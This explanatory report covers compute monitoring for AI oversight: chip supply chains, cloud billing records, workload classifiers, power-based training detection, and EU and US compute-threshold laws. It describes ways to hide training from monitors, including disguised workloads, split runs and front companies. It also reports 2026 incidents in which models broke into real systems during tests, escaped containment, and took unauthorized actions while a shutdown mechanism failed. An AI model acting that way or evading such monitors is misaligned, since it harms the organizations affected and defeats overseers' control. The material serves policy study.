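# Compute monitoring and the oversight of AI developers: trigger, replacement or check

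## What compute monitoring is and why it is proposed

Compute monitoring means collecting information about who holds AI chips, where the chips are, and how much computing they do. A government can gather this information from chip makers, data centers, cloud providers (companies that rent out computers over the internet), or the companies that build AI models. Most proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability.

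Developer oversight is a different activity, in which outsiders examine how a developer tests, secures, uses and releases its models. Examiners want to know whether the company checked for dangerous abilities before release, such as the ability to give useful help with a biological weapon. They also want to know whether a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), what staff do with models the public has never seen, and who inside the company can stop a release. Most of this information has to come from internal documents, test results and staff, so examiners need access to the company and enough expertise to judge what they find.

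People who favor compute monitoring disagree about how it should relate to the oversight of AI developers. Some would use chip records only to decide which companies to examine. Others think limits on computing could make much of the examination unnecessary.

### Compute, FLOP and chip-days

Compute means the computing work that trains or runs an AI model, or the hardware that does this work. The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Newcomers often confuse training compute with chip speed. Training compute is a total, counted in FLOP, while chip speed is a rate, counted in FLOP per second, so the two differ in the same way as the distance a car has covered and its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second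 and so performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

In practice, chips fall short of their rated speed, partly because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose a chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the figure for Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and a developer gets 40% of that out of it. Lawmakers have used a training total of 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for legal duties. How long would a training run of that size take?

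- One chip in one day: 0.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
- The whole run: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days, a chip-day being one chip at work for one day.
- On 30,000 chips: about 96 days.

Twice as many chips would finish the same computation in half the time at the same efficiency. The total compute determines only the number of chips multiplied by the days they run, so an observer who has counted the chips in a building still needs to know how long they ran and what they were used for.

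A run of this size is expensive for an outsider but small for the leading companies. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, gives the H100's 2022 release price as $34,000, so 30,000 chips would cost about $1 billion. OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (H100-equivalents adjust for speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.) If all of that capacity could work on one job at the same 40%, the run would take less than two days.

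### Training and inference

Training creates a model by passing a very large amount of data through it and adjusting its weights along the way. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs, for example when a chatbot answers a question. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it.

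Most proposals start with training because a large run ties up thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, whereas a leaked or stolen copy of a model can run on hardware too modest to attract attention. Inference still takes a lot of compute in total, because hundreds of millions of people use these models. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training. The same chips can often handle both training and inference.

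Compute monitoring depends on a link between compute and what models can do. Researchers have found that a model's average error falls smoothly as developers train with more compute, data and parameters, a pattern known as scaling laws. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months, and takes this as a sign that developers find the spending worthwhile. It also warns that scaling laws predict average error much better than they predict performance on any single task, which can jump unexpectedly.

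### The supply chain

Few companies handle an AI chip before it reaches a developer. The first stage is design, where the largest companies are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By late 2025, these five had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia alone accounted for over 66% of the computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's count.

Most of these companies send their chip designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components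 Explorer* (2026) calls the capacity for this step a "critical chokepoint". In this literature, a chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few firms that watching them covers most of the activity.

Newcomers struggle to enter the market. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and according to Barnett, new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. Huawei is the main exception to TSMC's dominance. After US export controls cut it off from TSMC, Huawei built up a separate manufacturing chain, and its chips made up roughly 6% of the 2025 total.

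A handful of firms also own most of the finished chips, which go into data centers. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *AI chips* places 72% of the AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

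The last stage is the cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably goes to other users, so anyone who monitors the whole supply chain will collect a lot of information about companies that don't build frontier models.

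### Why chips are easier to watch than ideas

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute practical to govern. It is detectable, because a large cluster needs an industrial building, cooling and a lot of electricity. They calculate that 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. At the same rate, the 30,000 chips in the example above would draw about 38 megawatts. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and each chip has a known speed and memory. Its supply is also concentrated, for the reasons just given.

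The other ingredients of AI do much worse. Once a researcher has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a state may track people. The authors rate the four inputs like this:

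| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, and they compare compute with other inputs to AI, not with direct examination of a developer. A regulator can accept every rating and still doubt that compute provides enough information about safety. Compute rated "detectable" may also go undetected. The authors point out that an operator could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data center does not identify the models inside it.

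### Why the question arises

A government could examine every frontier developer if there were only ever three or four, but there may eventually be too many for that. Performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by 3-fold to 60-fold a year according to estimates Barnett cites. A model that only the richest companies can afford to train now may be affordable for much smaller companies a few years later. Heim and Koessler expect that any fixed threshold will therefore come to cover less well-resourced developers, which would make the rules more burdensome and oversight more costly.

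Examining developers does not get cheaper nearly as fast. It takes people who can tell a thorough test for dangerous capabilities from a superficial one and judge whether a company's security would stop a determined intruder. Barnett describes the group of researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier as relatively small, and competent examiners probably come from much the same group, from which developers are also hiring. Each additional developer is another company to examine, but it can rely on existing chip fabricators and perhaps existing cloud providers. A regulator with a small staff therefore has an obvious reason to ask how much it could learn from a dozen or so suppliers.

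### Three roles for compute monitoring

The most modest proposal is to use compute to trigger an examination of a developer, but not to decide the result. Examiners would then not have to look at every developer. Heim and Koessler recommend this use and call it an "initial filter". A developer planning a run of 2.9 million chip-days would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the test results would determine which precautions it must take. Heim and Koessler say compute alone should not determine those precautions, because it is only a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

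Replacement goes much further, substituting compute monitoring or a limit on compute for the examination of developers. The clearest case is a compute cap, which no one may exceed however good their safety practices. In the regime Barnett outlines, states would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, gather all but the smaller clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track chip production so that new chips go only to those sites, and restrict research that would let developers achieve more with less compute. A proposed treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let owners keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work such as inference, provided the chips were in facilities that met monitoring and security requirements.

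Supporters of a cap want it mainly because they doubt that testing can show a frontier model to be safe, rather than to save examiners' time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development on demand. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course. They think that AI researchers have little to no understanding of how advanced systems work and no robust way to steer them. If they are right, even a skilled examiner could not be expected to certify a frontier model as safe. People who think that good tests can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one will see a cap as too blunt, because it would forbid both.

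In the third role, compute records serve as a check on what developers say about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as the ability of one party to attest to another's actions. Its list of claims that might need verifying includes the size and speed of training and inference compute, as well as safety testing. For example, a developer might report that its largest run of the year used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while its cloud provider's records show 2.9 million chip-days on a single linked cluster, enough for more than three times as much compute. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as failed runs, experiments or customer traffic, but the regulator now has a figure from outside the company and can ask the company to explain the difference.

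The three roles need different things from the records. A trigger can work with a rough total, since a mistake leads to only one unnecessary examination or one missed developer. A cap needs nearly complete coverage because, as Barnett says, enough untracked chips for one large training run could undermine it, even if governments could account for most of the world's stock. The worked example needed 30,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, about 22 times as much, although a developer would still have to bring together enough of those chips to train on them. A check depends on who keeps the records. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from other companies, which have their own logs and invoices, whereas Google DeepMind belongs to the same corporate group as the owner of its chips.

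## What compute records show and what they leave out

Records of AI computing come from four sources. Chip makers record their sales. Data center operators and power companies know how large each building is and how much electricity it uses. Cloud providers track what each customer rents, and developers log their own jobs. The developers' logs are the most detailed, but also the easiest for a developer to alter.

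### Chip sales and locations

Chip makers and their distributors know how many chips they sold, of what type and to whom. A regulator can use these sales records to work out the most computing that a buyer could do with the chips. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 30,000 H100s perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough for almost four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The sales record would be the same if the buyer spent the whole year running chatbots on them.

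Sales records reliably identify a chip's first buyer but are less reliable about later owners. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of twenty ways to monitor or control AI hardware, Ansari (2026) points out that export controls depend on officials being able to check who ends up using a chip and notice when someone diverts it through a third country, but provide no way to do either. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggest a registry where companies would have to report every sale and transfer of a cutting-edge AI chip. The registry would help detect diversion, as would a way to confirm a chip's location remotely, which researchers are working on. But neither would reveal much about OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips.

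### Data center capacity and power

Data center operators know how many chips a building holds and how fast the connections between chips are. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking. That threshold is about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. The training run in the earlier example needed only 30,000, so the rule would have missed some clusters large enough for frontier training, as Heim and colleagues noted at the time.

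Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site does and when. Power companies already meter it, and outsiders can look for a hidden site's waste heat with infrared cameras. But Ansari wrote in April 2026 that power use alone could not separate AI training from other large jobs such as climate simulation, and that no published study had measured how often such a method would raise a false alarm.

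A power meter that takes readings often enough may be able to distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, drawing less power during the exchange, so the power use of the whole cluster rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and reports results from simulated data centers. With at least two readings a second, the software recognized at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. It wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute periods in which the data center was mainly doing inference.

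A 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day at a data center doing only permitted inference, because a day has 288 such periods. When the software combined a full day of readings, it caught at least 87% of the runs that used the best disguise Kimpson and colleagues could find, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, training an equally good model with the disguise took between 1.9 and 3.7 times as much compute.

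These figures come from a mathematical model of data center power, and a real facility may be messier. The software also detects a regular cycle, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it.

### Cloud billing and usage

Cloud providers probably have the most useful records that an outsider can get. They need to know who their customers are and what they use, if only to send the right bill. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, read the privacy policies of others, and sorted the data as follows:

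| Data | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, payment details, places of login | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data, such as chips rented and hours used | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster data, such as power draw and traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at the cost of slower computing |
| Machine data, such as how busy each chip is | Some do | To some extent, probably at the cost of slower computing |
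| Code, training data and model settings | No | Providers normally cannot look |

Billing data puts an upper limit on how much computing a customer did. Suppose a customer rented 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. At full rated speed, the chips would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% efficiency they would perform 10²⁶, and at 20% half that. A provider that doesn't know how busy the chips were can't tell whether the customer passed a threshold of 10²⁶. The customer may also have divided the chips among many smaller jobs. It helps to know which machines had a fast connection to each other, since machines without one were probably not working on the same run.

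A provider can account only for its own machines, so a developer that split a model's training between two providers could stay below the threshold at both. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer using chips at the pace of a very large run stands out before the run is finished. They also suggest that providers share some information with each other. Neither step would cover companies that train on their own hardware unless the law treated those companies as their own providers, which Heim and colleagues recommend.

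Customer identity is the weakest part of these records. A customer could hide by renting through a front company, and the provider might have to investigate who controls that company, as banks do with risky clients. The burden would be limited because very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

### Telling training from inference

Providers can often guess what a customer is doing from the size of the order. A customer that rents tens of thousands of linked chips for three months is probably training something. To be more certain, the provider can classify the workload by working out the type of job from measurements such as power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep its chips steadily busy, produce regular patterns of traffic between machines, and exchange little data with the internet.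 They suggest that customers declare what they are running and that the provider check this by classifying the workload, following up when the result is unclear.

The research that Heim and colleagues could draw on in 2024 was encouraging but limited. One classifier, built on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, distinguished between AI jobs using ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that commercial data centers would get the same results, because researchers had mostly generated the test jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

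Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, have since tested a classifier on 1,404 runs across nine types of Nvidia chip, including jobs they had disguised. It uses nine measurements that the chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training a model. Training is hard to hide because, after the model processes some text, the chip also has to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing.

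The classifier's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, in which the person disguising the job had studied an earlier version of it. It did much better when several chips worked together, detecting at least 99.6% of disguised training. This is encouraging for monitoring large runs, but the biggest machines in the test had eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands of times as many.

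False alarms remain a problem if hidden training is rare. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. If a provider checked 1,000 jobs and 10 of them were undeclared training runs, it would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 30 innocent customers. The provider could accept this if each flag led to a few questions for the customer, but cutting off about 40 customers to stop 10 would be much harder to justify.

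All of this assumes that the measurements are genuine. When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider can take the measurements, but a developer that owns its chips controls the software that reports them and could send false numbers. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, says that current chips offer few measurements an outsider can trust, and instead looks for signs of activity in how long the chips take to respond. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid the chip's software by clamping a probe around its power cables. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of data. However, they tested only one chip, and inspectors would need physical access to the hardware.

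A regulator can therefore be fairly confident about large, openly declared training runs at commercial cloud providers, but much less confident about a company that owns its hardware and wants to hide something. Knowing that a job was inference may also matter more than it used to. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that developers increasingly get better results from a finished model by letting it compute longer on each question or giving it tools and memory. A regulator who looked only at training records would miss those gains.

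### Developers' own logs

Only the developer has a full account of its computing. Its logs can link each job to a model, separate failed runs from successful ones, and show how the company divides its compute between uses such as safety research and serving customers. They can also show whether two months of activity on a cluster were one training run or fifty experiments, which a provider cannot determine.

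Ansari writes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own training compute, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check the figure. Developers have a reason to underreport if a higher figure brings extra duties.

Developers might eventually be able to prove some things without opening their logs. Many recent chips have a protected area where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing or changing it, and the chip can then produce a signed statement about what ran there. Heim and colleagues think a developer could use this to show that it ran a certain safety test and got a certain result. When they wrote, no one had fully proven the technique in commercial use. Without it, a cloud provider cannot tell whether a customer tested its model without looking at the customer's code and data. Even with a signed result, someone would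 still have to judge whether the test was a good one.

### What no compute record contains

A regulator that had all of these records, all of them accurate, would know the size and dates of every large training run and who was responsible for it, but not whether the model was dangerous or whether the company was careful. Heim and colleagues seem to accept this, since they present their proposal as an addition to the regulation of AI developers, not a substitute for it.

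The most obvious gap in compute records is the results of dangerous-capability tests. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Cloud records could have shown that OpenAI was training a large model, but this evidence came from tests of the model itself. Such tests use so little compute that they would be easy to overlook among a developer's other workloads.

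The strength of a model's safeguards is just as hard to judge from outside. A company might run a second model to check requests for misuse, which would slightly increase the compute it uses for inference. The increase would be about the same whether the second model caught nearly every dangerous request or missed half.

Cloud providers know something about the security of model weights because they guard the buildings and maintain the networks. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful customer of a careful provider was safe from most opportunistic thieves but not from hackers working for a government. But the customer decides which of its employees can open the files, how well it trains them and how it protects its own software. A provider could see a large transfer of data out of the cluster without knowing whether it was a routine backup or a theft.

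In compute records, a developer's internal use of a model looks like any other inference. A provider may record that a customer's chips were answering requests, but those requests could come from the public, the company's engineers or AI agents writing the company's code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes different precautions for models in research, models used by its own staff and models open to the public. The company reviews a model before moving it from one stage to the next. An outsider would need the documents, and probably some interviews, to learn how demanding those reviews are or whether a model has ever failed one.

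### What the records would have shown in 2026

Several serious incidents in 2026 can be used to test this against real cases. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. A further search turned up a fourth case, from January. According to a detailed assessment Anthropic published in September, the four incidents consisted of seven test runs, each with a single copy of a model working for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

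The seven runs used very little compute. Even if each had an eight-chip machine to itself for 34 hours, together they would have used about 80 chip-days, compared with 2.9 million for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A provider would have seen ordinary inference by a customer that runs a lot of it.

Network records might have been more useful. Cloud providers measure the data that enters and leaves their clusters, so their records may have shown a supposedly isolated test contacting the outside world. But a provider would have had to know that the test was meant to be isolated to recognize this as a problem. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside traffic would have looked normal there, even though the model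 went on to take actions that no one had authorized.

Anthropic found its own cases by searching transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. The first search covered about 141,000 of them and missed the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look. Reading the transcripts was not enough to explain the behavior. In July, Anthropic thought the models had sincerely mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It later reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss signs that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. METR, an independent evaluator, is now investigating with access to transcripts and staff.

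Anthropic also tested several models in a simulation of one of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The company warns that the simulation may not predict real-world behavior. Still, a difference this large matters a lot to a regulator, and nobody could have found it from the total FLOP that went into each model.

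OpenAI's case is more favorable to compute monitoring. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A provider that classified workloads could have seen large training jobs stop and restart 11 days later. If power monitoring works as well in real data centers as it does in simulation, a meter outside the building might have detected the change within minutes. Records like these could help a regulator confirm that a company had kept a promise to stop.

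Compute records would not have shown why OpenAI's training stopped. Training also halts when hardware breaks, when a run ends or when engineers find a mistake in the data. The chips might not even have gone idle, since OpenAI could have used them to serve customers during the pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a mechanism for shutting the model down had also failed. That failure would be among the first things an examiner asked about, but it has no effect on a count of chip-hours.

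OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and had shifted resources toward safety. Such a shift is especially hard to track from outside because safety researchers also train and run models, which could keep the same chips just as busy.

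### Similar scale, different practice

The AI Safety Index, the best-known attempt to compare developers, suggests that companies with similar amounts of compute differ in how careful they are. If they were about equally careful, a regulator could use size as a guide to risk, and the gaps in the records would matter less. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The panel worked mainly from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

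Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, received grades in the D range. The most useful comparison is between Google and Meta, which are both among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. A regulator looking only at chip ownership would have had little reason to expect their grades to differ.

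The grades are a rough measure. They depend on the judgment of a small panel, and the institute that chose the indicators has strong views about AI risk. A company that publishes a lot will tend to do better than one that takes the same precautions but doesn't publicize them. The panel could not inspect the companies' internal records. It also gave its grades before the incidents of 2026, in which the two companies with the highest grades both lost control of models during testing or research.

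## How a compute threshold sets off duties for developers

Compute records can show who trained a large model, but not how careful the company was. Lawmakers have therefore mostly used compute to decide which companies must test their models and report on them. Rules in the European Union and three US states do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

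### The filter and the tests behind it

A lawmaker who writes such a rule must choose what to measure, where to draw the line and what to require of the companies above it. Heim and Koessler argue that the requirements should depend on how well the measurement tracks risk, with expensive or lasting duties reserved for better measurements. Training compute is only a rough guide to risk, so by their argument the duties it triggers should be cheap and easy to reverse.

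Their initial filter is therefore only the first of two stages. Crossing the threshold triggers notification and testing, and the test results determine which safeguards the developer needs. If the tests found that a model gave real help with making a biological weapon, for example, its developer would need strong protection against theft and misuse. Most AI models are too small to reach the first stage, which saves their developers the expense and the regulator the work.

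Some precautions can't wait for test results, because a thief could copy the weights during training, before testing is finished. Heim and Koessler accept that crossing the threshold can trigger a few safeguards immediately, such as better security for the weights, as long as the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Otherwise a model's safeguards would depend on compute alone.

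Test scores would track danger more closely than compute, but nobody has scores until there is a model to test. A developer can estimate compute in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter, or weight, and every token (a word or piece of a word in the training data): two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

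6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company has to make a calculation like this anyway to budget for the run, so reporting the answer takes very little extra work. A cloud provider can roughly check the figure against its bills without seeing the model's design or data.

Compute is also a reasonable guide to which companies can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, and for 10²⁵ about $7 million. They used an optimistic rental price and left out staff and earlier experiments. They also think compute is hard to game, because cutting training compute usually weakens the model, whereas a developer might be able to adjust a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less useful.

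Other areas of law use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. Having that many users makes a platform worth examining, though it doesn't prove that the platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should have no compute threshold, since a small model can infringe copyright and a simple hiring program can discriminate.

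*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, also recommends using compute as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. It suggests that compute could matter even where no statute mentions it. For instance, a court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm might consider the size of the training run.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

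The second stage needs a threshold of its own, because someone has to decide which test results call for more safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold and give each a different job:

| Threshold | What it measures | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Choosing which models to examine |
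| Capability | What the model can do in tests | Deciding whether it needs more safeguards |
| Risk | Estimated likelihood and severity of harm | Helping to set the capability thresholds |

In principle, a risk threshold is the best of the three, because it directly sets how much danger is acceptable. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For a nuclear plant, British regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

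Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI nearly that well, and a company that has to keep its estimated risk below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to be used mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a government decided that no AI model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than a certain amount. Experts would trace the steps by which a model could contribute to an attack and work out how capable it would have to be to exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and developers would test for it.

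Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the decision weighs harm to the public against the technology's benefits. A government that has set only a compute threshold has chosen which developers to question but not how much risk to accept, so someone else will have to judge whether the developers' answers are good enough.

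### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the lowest general threshold of the laws discussed here, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Its rules for the largest models work in this order:

1. The developer adds up the compute used to train the model. The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training on more specific material) and the production of synthetic data, which is training data that an AI model has generated.
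2. If the total is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the possibility of large-scale harm.
3. The developer notifies the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The duty applies once the model has crossed the threshold or the developer knows that it will.
4. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size.
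5. If the developer doesn't succeed, Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers.

These duties can also apply below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users and the quality of its training data. Developers of general-purpose models also have some duties regardless of model size, including writing technical documentation and adopting a copyright policy.

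The right to rebut the presumption is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended, because it lets a developer avoid precautions its model doesn't need. They were less comfortable with the duty to reduce risks, since a strict reading would let compute determine the safeguards. They proposed that the Act's codes of practice vary the required safeguards according to test results. Signing a code is voluntary, but a company that follows one can presume it is complying with the law. Most of the relevant developers have signed the code for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission.

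These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. During that first year its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, received information from developers and talked with them about improving their practices. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to fix problems. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

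The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act, but not the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, moved the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those rules depend on what people use an AI system for.

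The Office may not have enough people to use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A compute threshold reduces the number of models officials have to consider, but they still need experts to judge the evaluations and any rebuttals they receive.

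In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed 10²⁵ FLOP at the frontier of AI development. By December 2025, OpenAI's chips could do that much computing in about four hours. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Heim and Koessler think it should move with the frontier, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

### California, New York and Illinois

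Three US states have set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. California acted first, passing SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a general-purpose model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

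Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue alone does not bring a company under the law, so a company with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10²⁶ FLOP has no duties as a frontier developer.

Here is how the law applies to a large developer as it builds and releases a model:

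1. The developer publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards based on the results, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally.
2. While the company uses its models internally, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.
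3. By the time it releases a new model, the company publishes a transparency report. The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and summarizes the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.
4. The company reports any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

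A frontier developer with less revenue must publish only the basic facts in its transparency report, not risk assessments. It must still report incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois followed with laws that share California's two tests and most of its duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly), spreads its main duties over two years.

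| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue for heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, from January 2027 | Large developers, from January 2028 |
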